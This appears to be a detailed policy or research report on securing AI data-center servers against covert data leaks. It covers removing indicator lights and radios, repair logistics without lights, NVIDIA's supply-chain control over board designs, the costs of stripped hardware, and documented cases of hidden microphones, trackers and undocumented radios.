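Most of the information the lights show is also available elsewhere. Lenovo's *Compute tray problems* explains that an administrator can download a tray's event log, parts inventory and sensor status from its BMC. Without the lights, a technician mainly loses the ability to tell which of thousands of identical trays an entry on a screen refers to.

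### How many repair visits would there be?

If a company has 50,000 servers and 5% of them need a repair each year, it makes 2,500 repairs a year, or about seven a day. Published failure rates suggest that AI servers need repairs more often than this.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5%, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If these rates apply to whole servers, 50,000 servers would have 33 to 82 failures a day.

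Meta's experience is similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. The most common causes were GPU memory (22.9%) and devices on the PCIe connections inside the server (18%). At that rate, 50,000 servers would have 115 interruptions a day, about 90 of them from hardware. The real number could be higher, because the paper also reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is almost three times as many per server, assuming eight GPUs in each.

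Lablup's cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, a rate that would mean about 245 a day at this scale. But 17 is a small sample, and not every failure requires a repair. For ten of the 17, the recommended response was to restart the job, reset the GPU or reboot the server, all of which an administrator can do remotely.

*Leto* (2026) cites one study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures, and another of 256 GPUs, where it was enough for 73%. If the same range applied to Meta's 115 interruptions a day, 31 to 89 of them would need more than a restart, and some of those would need only a reset.

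Failed network connections add more work. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour even if each connection lasted five years on average. That assumption is pessimistic. It implies that about 1.7% of connections fail each month, nearly 30 times the measured rate of 0.057% from Alibaba that *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites. At Alibaba's rate, 50,000 servers with eight connections each would have 7 or 8 failures a day.

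| Basis | Per day at 50,000 servers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed 5% a year | 7 | Repairs |
| IBM, cited in *ReviveMoE* | 33–82 | Hardware failures |
| Meta, Salpekar and colleagues | 115 | Interruptions, 78% from hardware |
| Lablup | 245 | Failures, many fixed remotely |
| Alibaba, cited in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 7–8 | Failed network connections |

Thirty to 80 visits a day seems more realistic than seven. If a technician needs five extra minutes per visit to find and confirm the right tray, seven visits add 35 minutes of work a day and 80 visits add less than seven hours. Handling 80 visits would take one additional technician on duty, for racks that would cost about $11 billion in total at the $4 million each that MIRI assumes.

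Five minutes is also short compared with the whole repair. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the average time to return a faulty server to use in a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips fell from about 55 hours to 5 hours over six months in 2025. These times exclude any wait for replacement hardware.

Pulling out the wrong tray would be more expensive. In most large training jobs, every GPU has to wait when one server stops, and Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting could take up to 10 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. A 10-minute restart would waste nearly 17,000 hours of GPU time. If missing lights caused a mistake in 1% of 80 daily visits, the company would have about 0.8 extra interruptions a day. That would add less than 1% to the 115 it could already expect at Meta's rate, but the extra interruptions would still be worth preventing.

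### How to find a tray without a light

Printed labels are the cheapest substitute. Each rack and each slot in it needs a number, and each tray needs its serial number on the front. SecureDrop's guide similarly recommends a label maker because identical USB sticks are easy to mix up. The buyer should check the labels for radio parts. The front of an Exadata storage server has a printed serial number and a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag, according to an Oracle manual (2019). The tag is a small radio part, so an order for stripped servers should exclude it.

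A position map is a database that lists each tray's rack and slot by serial number. An administrator sees a fault in the BMC's log, looks up the tray and sends the technician to, for example, rack 1,204, slot 7. The map is wrong if someone moves a tray and forgets to record it. A technician can catch this by comparing the serial number on the tray with the one on the repair order.

For a stronger check, the technician can unplug the tray's management cable and ask the administrator which BMC has disappeared from the network. This doesn't interrupt training, because the training data travels over other cables. If the wrong BMC disappears, the technician plugs the cable back in. The check doesn't work if the BMC has already failed, but the technician can then unplug the neighboring trays' cables one at a time and identify the broken tray by elimination.

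A handheld reader on a cable could replace more of the lights' functions than a label or a map can, because it could show the serial number, the fault and whether a drive is safe to remove. But it would connect to one BMC after another, so malware could use it to spread, or to carry data from a Weight Enclave to a less protected part of the site. The company would need separate readers for each zone, and preferably a connection that can only send data from the tray to the reader. A reader with no storage and no radio would be safer than a laptop.

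The last option is to keep a few lights behind a closed door. A switch on the door could cut their power while it is shut, so that no light shows through mesh or gaps. The switch has to break the circuit itself, because a signal to the BMC would leave firmware in control of the lights. One locator light and one fault light per tray, instead of 24 lights, would be enough for most repairs. A technician with a hidden phone could still record the two lights, but if a filter limited how fast they could change, a half-hour visit would yield roughly a kilobyte, which is still enough for a cryptographic key.

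Labels, a position map and the cable check should be enough for most companies, and none of them requires new hardware. The administrator should also shut down the tray before a technician removes a drive, because without the white light the technician can't see that the drive is still in use. This causes little extra disruption if the tray is already out of service. Lights on power supplies are harder to deal with because every replacement supply arrives with its own. Covering them is more practical than removing them, provided that the technician moves the cover to the new supply.

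## Can the server industry supply such machines?

The server industry can probably supply such machines to a buyer who orders thousands of compute trays and asks early enough. Electronics factories routinely leave parts off circuit boards. Getting permission is harder than doing the work, because NVIDIA fixes most of the tray's design in its newest systems and lets customers change only a few of the boards. Companies that design their own AI chips have far more freedom.

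### How an AI server gets built

NVIDIA designs the GPU and, in its rack-scale systems, the board that carries it. A contract manufacturer solders the components onto the board. The board then goes to an original design manufacturer (ODM), a company that designs and builds servers for large operators or other brands. The ODM fits the boards into a tray, and the same company or another one installs the trays in a rack. The operator then connects the rack in a data center. The industry calls a finished circuit board level 6, a complete tray level 10 and a full rack level 11.

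Only a few companies do this work at scale. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, names Wistron and Foxconn as the main level 6 suppliers for both Blackwell (the generation of the GB200 and GB300) and Vera Rubin. Many manufacturers bought Blackwell boards from NVIDIA and built their own trays around them. For Vera Rubin, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated tray assembly. Smaller manufacturers can hire one of the three or put the trays together by hand.

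The company that designs a board controls its bill of materials, and the factory can't drop a component from that list on its own authority. A buyer who wants a light removed from one of NVIDIA's boards therefore needs NVIDIA's agreement, even if Foxconn makes the board and a third company sells the finished rack.

| Stage of a Vera Rubin system | Who does the work | Who controls the bill of materials |
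|---|---|---|
| Main boards (level 6) | Mainly Wistron and Foxconn | NVIDIA |
| Compute tray (level 10) | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and some smaller companies | NVIDIA, except for three kinds of module |
| Rack (level 11) | ODMs and server brands | Operator and rack builder, within NVIDIA's design |
| Drives and power supplies | Their own manufacturers | Those manufacturers |

An AI company that rents its computers from a cloud operator does not order the machines itself, so it cannot set conditions on the purchase. It has to persuade the operator to buy different machines.

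### How much of the tray NVIDIA fixes

Buyers had more choice two years ago. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) counted dozens of ways to deploy the GB200. They expected Meta to use a special board called Ariel, with one GPU per CPU instead of two, in some of its racks. According to Chu and colleagues, the front half of the GB300 tray differs a great deal between operators, who choose their own network cards, drives, power boards and management boards.

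Vera Rubin is more uniform. NVIDIA removed the cables inside the tray, because workers often damaged them during assembly. Each board is now part of a module that plugs into a central circuit board, the midplane. A tray has six kinds of module:

- two Strata modules, each with two GPUs and a CPU
- four Orchid modules, each with two network chips, two high-speed ports and a slot for a drive
- the midplane
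- a power delivery module
- a BlueField-4 module, which connects the tray to the operator's ordinary network
- a management module, which holds the BMC

NVIDIA allows customers to replace only the last three with their own designs, which must match the shape and connectors of the originals. Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest operators to replace BlueField-4, partly because it is expensive. CoreWeave and smaller cloud companies are likely to keep it because they are less able to design their own hardware.

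In late 2025, Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* described an unofficial report from the bank that NVIDIA would ship finished level 10 trays, which probably account for about 90% of a server's cost. NVIDIA's partners would still assemble and test the racks and add their own BMC and management software. According to TrendForce (2025), Wistron said on an earnings call that it was still handling the work and that the reported change would have no major impact.

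Both accounts can be true, because NVIDIA can own the design and sell the tray while paying Wistron to build it. Either way, the management board is one of the few parts a buyer can still choose.

The buyer can't redesign the Orchid modules, which matters most for the lights. In the arrangement that Chu and colleagues consider most likely, a Vera Rubin tray has eight high-speed ports and four drives. If NVIDIA has kept the GB300's pattern of one light per port, two per drive and four for the system, the tray has 20 lights, and 16 of them belong to ports and drives on the Orchid modules. If the buyer's software can run without local storage, it could leave the drive slots empty, which would remove eight of the 16 lights if they are built into the drives. It would have to ask NVIDIA to deal with the port lights.

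NVIDIA has commercial reasons to refuse. It says the new design cuts the time to assemble a tray from two hours to five minutes, and the saving depends on every tray being the same. Joe DeLaere, who leads its AI infrastructure solutions, said in October 2026 that the industry's real bottleneck was how fast the world could manufacture and deploy AI data centers (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). As long as NVIDIA can sell every standard tray it makes, it has little reason to offer a special one.

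But leaving a light off an Orchid module wouldn't slow down tray assembly. The factory would omit the light at level 6, when it solders the board, and the finished module would have the same shape and connectors as any other. The objection is stronger for changes that someone has to make by hand at level 10.

Large customers can also put pressure on NVIDIA. When the company ran into trouble with a later rack design, it dropped a stopgap version after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026). Customers with that much influence can probably also get a few indicator lights removed, if they care enough to press for it.

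NVIDIA's Vera Rubin tray already uses only liquid cooling and has no fans, so it can't leak data through fan noise. This security benefit is a side effect of a design NVIDIA chose for cooling reasons.

In October 2026, NVIDIA gave its main rack and compute tray designs for Vera Rubin to the Open Compute Project (OCP). The accompanying specification, MGX 1.2, includes configurable bays for network and other connections (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*). Publishing the designs makes it easier for another company to build a replacement module that fits, and lets a buyer's engineers compare the delivered hardware with the designs. But it doesn't oblige NVIDIA to sell a board with parts left out.

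### Companies with their own chips

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips as well as buying NVIDIA's. For servers built around their own chips, they can specify the boards, tray and rack, so they choose the components for most of the machine. Google, for example, could leave port lights out of the design of its next server.

The same factories often build both standard and custom servers. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reports that Taiwan's server manufacturers were relying partly on revenue from custom-chip servers, led by Google's and Amazon's, while Vera Rubin production was starting up. So the industry can build large numbers of servers to one customer's specification.

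AMD's Helios system is somewhere in between. AMD sells the GPU board and buys some of the memory, while the companies that assemble the racks buy the rest. This suggests that a buyer has more say over the remaining boards than with Vera Rubin, though who buys the memory is only weak evidence of who may omit an indicator light.

Although the four companies own their chip designs, they still get power supplies, drives and many network parts from outside suppliers, each with its own bill of materials. They also buy NVIDIA racks in large numbers, and for those they face the same limits as other customers. Amazon has a version of the Vera Rubin tray with its own network hardware, but that hardware has to fit the space NVIDIA allows.

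### Replacing only the management board

Many newer servers, including Meta's Catalina and the Vera Rubin tray, have the BMC on a separate card, the DC-SCM (Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module), instead of on the main circuit board. The OCP standard for this card defines its connector, electrical signals and size, so a buyer can replace the card and keep the rest of the server.

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, has shown that a buyer can design its own control module. *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (Cloudflare, 2023) describes a card that the company developed with Lenovo. The card uses the same AST2600 chip as Catalina and adds a second chip that checks the BMC's firmware. Cloudflare and Lenovo published the circuit diagrams, board layout and full bill of materials through the OCP, so another buyer could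 start from that list and remove the parts it doesn't want.

A management card is also much simpler to make than a main board. Cloudflare's main board needs at least 14 layers of copper and an expensive insulating material that can carry very fast signals. The card needs only eight or ten layers and a cheaper material.

Buyers who don't want to design a card can choose an existing one. Flex sells a card with open-source BMC software, and Antmicro (2025), an engineering company, released an open-source reference design. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the standard's early adopters, according to Electronic Design. Replacing the card is ordinary maintenance on some commercial servers, and Lenovo's *Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) replacement* describes how to remove and install it.

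A buyer with its own card could leave out any buzzer or light on it, connect the BMC's unused analog inputs to ground and install firmware it has checked. The buyer might also gain some control over lights elsewhere in the tray. Antmicro (2026) describes a link in newer versions of the standard that carries many slow signals between the card and the main board over four pairs of wires, with a programmable chip at each end. If the signals for the system lights travel over this link, the buyer could program the chip on its card to keep those lights off, even when the BMC signals them to turn on. But this works only if the BMC can't reprogram the chip, and it is still a weaker protection than omitting the lights from the board.

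Not every card works in every server. The standard leaves some choices to the designer, and Cloudflare had to settle details such as the front plate, the lock that holds the card in place and what each BMC pin does. Flex's card works only in servers whose connector has the matching pin layout. The Open Compute Project has been working on another specification for the circuits on the main board, which should make cards more interchangeable.

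A new management card also doesn't replace every BMC in the tray. The BlueField-4 module for Vera Rubin has its own AST2600, so the buyer would have to replace that module too, which the largest operators mostly plan to do anyway. Neither replacement removes the port and drive lights, so a new card is a good first step but leaves most of the tray's lights in place.

### Do OCP's specifications require lights?

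Standard network cards come with indicator lights. The Open Compute Project's *OCP NIC 3.0 Design Specification* (2019) defines a widely used type of plug-in network card. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 card of this type has two lights per port, one for speed and one for the state of the connection.

The newer ConnectX-9 card has a small logic chip that controls one of the port lights. According to NVIDIA's manual, the chip also runs a serial connection that carries the card's status to the server under the OCP standard. The manufacturer should therefore keep the chip and leave off only the light or its resistor, as with the shared control chip on the Vera Rubin board.

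Specifications for drives and power shelves may well call for lights too, since technicians rely on them. The buyer's engineers should check the exact wording of each specification named in the order, because negotiating the removal of a required light ("shall") is different from negotiating the removal of an optional one ("may").

A buyer and supplier can legally agree to leave out particular lights even if an OCP specification requires them. The specification binds a supplier only if the supplier has agreed to follow it, usually in a contract or in order to advertise that its product complies, and the buyer's contract can include an exception for those lights. The supplier might then be unable to market that version as compliant, but this hardly matters for a product it makes for one customer.

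The requirement could still matter in practice, because other companies' test equipment and software may expect the standard arrangement. For example, a server that checks every network card for a working light would reject a card whose light had been removed. This is another reason to leave the control chip on the board.

### Precedents for leaving parts out

OCP began with servers that had fewer parts. When Facebook started the project in 2011, it published designs without logos, paint or decorative front panels, which cost money and blocked airflow. Facebook designed the machines for its own use, so it didn't need to persuade a supplier that other customers wouldn't miss these features.

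Operators of AI servers have since done the same with working components. NVIDIA's reference design for the GB200 had two BlueField-3 network processors in each tray. Patel and colleagues pointed out that operators could leave one out because the two halves of the tray can share a network connection, and expected most operators to use none. An operator willing to leave out an expensive network processor to save money already has the contracts and procedures for leaving out indicator lights.

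PC makers sell many business desktops without a wireless card, and some laptops without a camera. Equipment for government use is closer in purpose to the servers discussed here. Specialist suppliers modify ordinary phones and computers for rooms that handle classified information, for instance by removing microphones. These products show that companies will sell equipment with fewer parts when enough customers ask for it.

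PCs sold without Wi-Fi or cameras are weaker evidence for AI servers. A PC's Wi-Fi card usually sits in a socket and its camera is a separate unit, so the maker can offer both versions without changing the main board. Many agencies also want the same version, which makes it worth listing in a catalogue. AI companies could create similar demand by agreeing on one list of unwanted parts, so that a supplier could make one special version instead of one for each company. Security staff from several of these companies already contribute to the SL5 Task Force.

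### Why leaving a part off is cheaper than redesigning the board

A circuit board has copper pads where its components go. In the factory, a machine takes components from reels and places each one at the position given in its program. To leave a part off, an engineer marks it "do not populate" on the bill of materials, and the machine skips that position, with no change to the copper underneath.

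A redesign changes the board's copper wiring, so engineers have to draw a new layout, order prototypes and check that every fast signal still arrives cleanly. This is hard on a Vera Rubin tray, where signals travel about 50 centimeters across circuit boards between the main boards and the front of the tray. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues reported that NVIDIA was considering a cheaper glass cloth for some of the boards and would decide after testing how well it carried the signals. If even the type of glass cloth can affect the signals, engineers will probably not want to reroute a board just to remove a light.

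Board problems can also cause long delays. James reports SemiAnalysis's finding that trouble with a midplane pushed NVIDIA's Kyber rack back to 2028. Kyber is a new and unusually difficult design, so a small revision to an existing board should take far less time. Still, the case shows why manufacturers avoid changing a board that works.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that changes to the chip or main board would take one to four years to reach all leading AI accelerators, with the manufacturers' help. The paper considers how to add a processor that monitors what the accelerator does, which is much more work than leaving a part off. It suggests replacing an existing part, such as the network card or the BMC, as a faster route. A buyer of stripped servers could do the same.

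### What an unpopulated version still costs

An indicator light costs a few cents, so removing it saves almost nothing on parts. The added costs come from having two versions of the same product.

The stripped board needs its own part number. Without one, a warehouse could ship the standard board by mistake, and neither the factory nor the buyer would have a record of which version belongs in which tray. Every document that mentions the board, including test instructions and repair manuals, then has to cover both versions.

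The firmware also has to work without the missing part. A BMC that can't find an expected temperature sensor might report a fault, run the cooling at full power or prevent the machine from starting. Missing lights cause less trouble, because a simple light doesn't report back to the chip that controls it. Cloudflare uses one firmware image for several servers, and the image loads the right device tree after identifying the product it is running on. This approach would help with both missing sensors and missing lights. A stripped version would need one more device tree, and the rest of the firmware could stay the same.

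Engineers then have to retest the stripped board. Factories check finished boards automatically, and a test that looks for a lit indicator would fail every stripped board. The engineers have to change that test and then confirm that the stripped version runs properly at full load. This should be quick if only lights and a buzzer are missing. Removing a sensor takes more care, because they have to show that the tray still shuts down safely when its cooling fails.

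Spare parts could easily cost more than the engineering. A company that runs both versions has to keep separate spares, because installing a standard tray in a stripped rack brings the lights back. Suppose separate stocks require 50 extra trays for a fleet of 10,000. At $4 million per rack and 18 trays per rack, a tray costs about $222,000, so the extra stock ties up about $11 million.

The buyer can reduce this in two ways. It can keep spare modules instead of whole trays, which Vera Rubin's plug-in design makes easier. Or it can order the stripped version for all its data centers, so that it needs only one stock of spares. A stripped tray works anywhere a standard one does, although technicians at the less sensitive sites would also have to work without indicator lights.

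Finally, the supplier may set a minimum order, because it has to stop the line, load a different program and keep the two versions apart, which it won't want to do for 40 boards. According to the reports on complete trays, NVIDIA's new arrangement would also reduce the ODMs' profit margins, so they would be less able to absorb the cost of this work and more likely to bill for it separately.

### A worked example

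Suppose a company orders 10,000 compute trays. ASUS's version of the Vera Rubin rack holds 18 of them, as the GB200 rack does, so the order fills about 556 racks. MIRI assumed a price of $4 million per rack in its study of data-center monitoring. At that price, the hardware costs about $2.2 billion.

If the supplier also charges $2 million for the engineering, which covers the new part numbers, firmware changes and tests, that adds $200 to each tray, or 0.09% of the price. The $2 million is a guess, but a fairly generous one for a change that doesn't alter the copper in the circuit boards. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would tolerate much larger increases for their monitoring hardware, of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it.

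The cost per tray depends heavily on the size of the order:

| Trays ordered | Racks | Engineering cost per tray | Share of hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 556 | $200 | 0.09% |
| 900 | 50 | $2,222 | 1% |
| 500 | 28 | $4,000 | 1.8% |
| 90 | 5 | $22,222 | 10% |

A company that wants only a few racks for its most sensitive models would do better to share a modified server design with other buyers, or to cover the indicator lights.

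Delay is much more expensive. If the company writes off the $2.2 billion evenly over five years, each week of delay costs roughly $8.5 million, so the whole engineering bill equals less than two days of delay. A month's delay would cost about $37 million, and three months about $111 million.

The $8.5 million is better understood as a minimum value for a week's use of the hardware, since a company doesn't lose money on a machine it hasn't paid for yet. A company that buys a machine expects to earn at least its price back over the machine's life. Late delivery shortens that life, because newer models will overtake the hardware on the same date whenever it arrives. The data center also stands partly empty in the meantime, with its power connection and staff already paid for.

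The figure is probably too low for current hardware. Chu and colleagues put the capital cost of a Vera Rubin system at $3.28 per GPU per hour for a large operator that uses Arista network switches, assuming a life of four years. The 10,000 trays hold 40,000 GPUs, so their capital cost is $22 million per week, and the $2 million of engineering equals about 15 hours of that cost. The higher figure reflects newer equipment and a shorter assumed life. Chu and colleagues note that most operators use five or six years in their accounts.

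The buyer should therefore aim mainly to keep the change from delaying delivery, even if that makes the engineering more expensive. One way is to have the supplier test the stripped version alongside the standard one before mass production starts. Another is to accept standard trays in the first deliveries and use them for less sensitive work. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 trays have to be stripped and only those arrive late, a week's delay costs $0.85 million instead of $8.5 million.

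A buyer could also limit in advance how long it will wait. For instance, the contract could give the supplier two weeks to deliver the stripped version, after which the supplier would ship standard trays and the buyer would cover the lights. This compromise is reasonable for lights. It would be a poor one for a radio, but these trays don't appear to have one, and the contract could forbid it.

### Engaging suppliers early, or building from scratch

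Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to start years ahead, so that SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029. Under control SA-4, a company's purchase contract includes its security requirements and the tests that the hardware must pass before the company accepts it. For AI accelerators, the draft advises talking to the chip maker while the chip is still being designed, because nobody can add a security feature after the design has gone to the factory.

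The features listed under SA-4 in the draft are functions inside the chip, such as encrypted connections between accelerators and a built-in identity that nobody can forge. The draft doesn't mention leaving parts off the board. Server makers need much less notice to omit lights and buzzers than chipmakers need to add a chip function, so the draft's timetable is too pessimistic for those parts. The timetable is more realistic for limits on a GPU's own sensors, because NVIDIA would have to design those limits into the chip or its protected firmware.

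SA-4 is still useful for stripped servers because it makes the absence of a part a contractual obligation for the supplier. A contract could list the forbidden components by type and require a new approval whenever the bill of materials changes. Under another control, SR-3(3), the main supplier passes such requirements on to its subcontractors, which matters because the company that solders the board may be three subcontracts removed from the one that signs the contract.

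Control SA-20 goes further and lets a company develop critical components itself. The draft recommends this where supply chain risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't specify which components those are or how much risk is too much. The company also has to keep the source code, build scripts and tests to maintain the component later. The management card is the obvious candidate, because Cloudflare has already done something similar with one partner. A custom GPU board would be much harder and would need NVIDIA's cooperation.

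Customization also creates a security risk. If a factory makes a special board for one customer, everyone who handles it can tell that it is going to a high-security site, so an attacker knows which boards to put an implant in. With standard boards, the attacker would have to tamper with many more or find out which ones go where. But NIST notes, in its explanation of a related control, that customized components can make substitutions easier to detect. The best compromise is probably to order the stripped version for many ordinary sites as well, so that the part number doesn't reveal the destination.

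RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead favours designing the whole facility around the few things it has to do. It proposes data centers that only run trained models for users. Each would have strictly separated parts, links that physically allow data to travel in only one direction, and components with no more features than they need. Engineers would prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components do what they should. RAND argues that companies could build such centers now with proven technology, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

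A purpose-built machine would leave out the unwanted parts, so nobody would have to find and remove them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), supports the general point that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. It also warns that AI data centers depend on some components from China and that independent researchers have trouble studying AI hardware because the designs are secret. A purpose-built machine could avoid some of those components and come with complete documentation.

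But RAND's centers would have few outside connections, software that nobody can readily change and tight limits on who may enter. Researchers who train new models could hardly work this way, because they change their software constantly and have to move large amounts of data. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says that the restrictions limit their wider use. The centers would presumably also need powerful accelerators, and it seems unlikely that anyone would develop a new one just for them. If nobody did, the designers would face the same negotiation with NVIDIA or another chip maker over the boards that carry the chips.

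The more practical course for a company that trains large models is to change what it can in the current generation and request other changes for the next. It can order its own management card now and ask NVIDIA to leave the port lights off future Orchid modules. It should request changes inside the chip from NVIDIA immediately. If those changes take the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne estimate, a request at the end of 2026 would produce hardware between late 2027 and late 2030, and the later part of that range would miss the Task Force's target.

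## How can a buyer tell that one server has no hidden radio or microphone?

A buyer can find any radio or microphone in a server's normal design, and will probably find one that somebody added carelessly. But no set of tests can rule out a part that an expert hid inside another component. Software checks help least, because they list only the parts that respond to them.

A server may contain an unwanted part because the manufacturer reused a board that already had it, investigators added it during shipping, or a hostile state implanted it. The public evidence is strongest for reused boards and weakest for implants by hostile states.

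### A microphone left over from another product

The NanoKVM is a small remote-management device from the Chinese company Sipeed. An administrator plugs it into a computer's video and USB sockets and can then control the machine, including its BIOS settings, from a web browser. With an accessory, it can also switch the computer on and off. It provides many of the functions of a BMC for computers that don't have one, and costs between €30 and €60.

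In *How I discovered a hidden microphone on a Chinese NanoKVM* (Telefoncek.si, February 2025), a Slovenian security researcher described finding a 2-by-1-millimeter microphone on the device's circuit board that the official documentation didn't clearly mention. The device came with standard Linux tools for recording sound, and early units allowed remote login with a preset password. The researcher logged in, recorded sound with two short commands and found the quality surprisingly good. He attributed the device's many security problems to negligence and rushed development, not malice.

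Sipeed denied hiding anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *February report from researcher found Chinese KVM had an unclearly documented microphone* (2025). The NanoKVM contains a general-purpose computer board, the LicheeRV Nano, and Sipeed had listed the microphone on that board's page from the start. The NanoKVM's own page linked to a document about the board but didn't mention the microphone at launch. Sipeed also pointed out that its product photographs had always shown the microphone. It has since added the microphone to the NanoKVM's page and to its retail listings.

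In written answers published in NASCompares' *Is the Sipeed NanoKVM Safe?*, Sipeed said it had kept the NanoKVM's microphone to simplify its inventory. The board already came in four versions, with different combinations of Wi-Fi and wired networking, and every extra option would have doubled the number. This explanation is believable. *Risks of OOB Access via IP KVM Devices* (Ullrich, 2026) notes that Sipeed also builds cameras around the same board, and a camera has an obvious use for a microphone. Server manufacturers would have the same reason to resist offering a version with such parts removed. The NanoKVM models for which Sipeed designed its own board have no microphone.

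Sipeed also argued that the microphone adds no risk, because an attacker who controls the NanoKVM could already record sound through the connected computer's own microphone. Hackaday similarly argued that anyone who can use the microphone must already be logged in, which is a bigger problem, and that the microphone could help an administrator listen for warning beeps. These arguments may be reasonable for a home office, but they're wrong for an air-gapped AI server, because the NVL72 trays don't appear to have a microphone. Attaching a NanoKVM to one would give malware a way to receive commands by sound.

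Sipeed has removed the audio drivers from newer firmware and said it would leave the microphone off the next batch, "purely for psychological comfort". An intruder who controls the device could reinstall the drivers, so owners of older units would have to desolder the microphone, which the researcher advises doing with a microscope or magnifying glass.

A careful buyer could have found the NanoKVM's microphone before ordering by looking up the board inside it or studying the photographs. Reading only the product's own page would not have been enough.

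### Trackers in shipments of AI servers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced AI chips to catch smugglers sending them to China in breach of export restrictions. The story, carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge who said that the authorities did this only to selected shipments under investigation.

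Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, and said the trackers were usually in the packaging. But in one 2024 case, two of these people described large trackers on the boxes of a Dell shipment and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Some were about the size of a smartphone, and Fortune (2025) reports that others were much smaller.

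Dell said it wasn't aware of any such government program, and Supermicro declined to comment. NVIDIA said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, which is consistent with the report because nobody had accused NVIDIA of that. All the sources were anonymous, but several people at different points in the supply chain gave similar accounts.

An AI company that buys servers legally is unlikely to receive one of these trackers. The case matters because somebody apparently put a device inside an AI server after it left the factory, so a delivered machine could contain a radio even if the manufacturer's bill of materials was accurate. A foreign intelligence service could do the same. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), documents released by Edward Snowden described US agencies putting surveillance tools in routers and other hardware before shipment abroad.

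SiliconANGLE, citing Reuters, also reports that smugglers now routinely check Dell and Supermicro shipments for trackers and have sometimes removed them. So a search can find trackers, although nobody outside the investigations knows how many the smugglers missed.

### Radios in inverters and batteries

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert a panel's direct current into alternating current for the grid. According to the text in TechCentral, they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The experts found the devices by taking equipment apart.

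The story relied on two unnamed people, who wouldn't name the manufacturers or give the number of devices. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that undocumented functions "may not have malicious intent", but that buyers need to know what their equipment can do. *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (Schneier, 2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for named sources.

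Later government warnings add only limited confirmation. In August 2025, the Federal Highway Administration warned about undocumented cellular radios in foreign-made inverters and battery systems, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The Department of Transportation said the warning summarized "public and unclassified reporting", so it may be based on the same discoveries. pv magazine quotes a complaint that the warning still didn't make clear which equipment was suspect.

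The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) states that a Department of Energy report corroborates the news stories. But the Department of Energy report dates from November 2024, six months before the Reuters story, so it could be a source of their claims rather than an independent check on them.

In July 2026, the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. FCC (2026) quotes dependence on foreign suppliers and the inverters' ordinary remote connections as the reasons. It doesn't cite hidden radios.

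As with the NanoKVM's microphone, the most likely explanation for at least some of these radios is that a manufacturer used a standard communications module and didn't document it properly. The radios are still a problem for an isolated AI data center, because its backup power system has inverters and batteries, and a check that covers only the servers would miss any radios inside them.

### The disputed Supermicro chips

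In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that China had infiltrated the manufacture of Supermicro's motherboards and added chips that could steal data. The magazine relied on anonymous sources in companies and the US government (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). The alleged customers for these motherboards included Apple and Amazon.

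Supermicro (2018) replied the same day that it had never found such a chip and that no customer had reported one. Apple and Amazon also denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and the British intelligence agency GCHQ backed the two companies' denials, according to Graham Cluley's *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards*. Supermicro then hired the investigation firm Nardello & Co., which tested current boards and boards of the types sold to Apple and Amazon and found nothing malicious.

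Bloomberg stood by its reporting. NBC News' *Supermicro says investigation found no evidence of 'malicious hardware' reported by Bloomberg* quotes a spokesperson who said that 17 sources had confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other parts of the attack.

The denials are more convincing. Supermicro paid for the audit, and an audit of some boards can't show that every board the company ever sold was free of implants. But an implant is a physical object that somebody could photograph and X-ray, and nobody has publicly produced one of these boards in the eight years since. A buyer should treat the story as an unproven allegation about an attack that is technically possible.

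| Case | How the part got there | Strength of the public evidence | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoKVM microphone | Came with a reused board | Strong; the maker confirms the part | Parts list of the reused board |
| Trackers in AI servers | Added during shipping, apparently by US authorities | Fairly good; several anonymous sources | Opening the server and looking |
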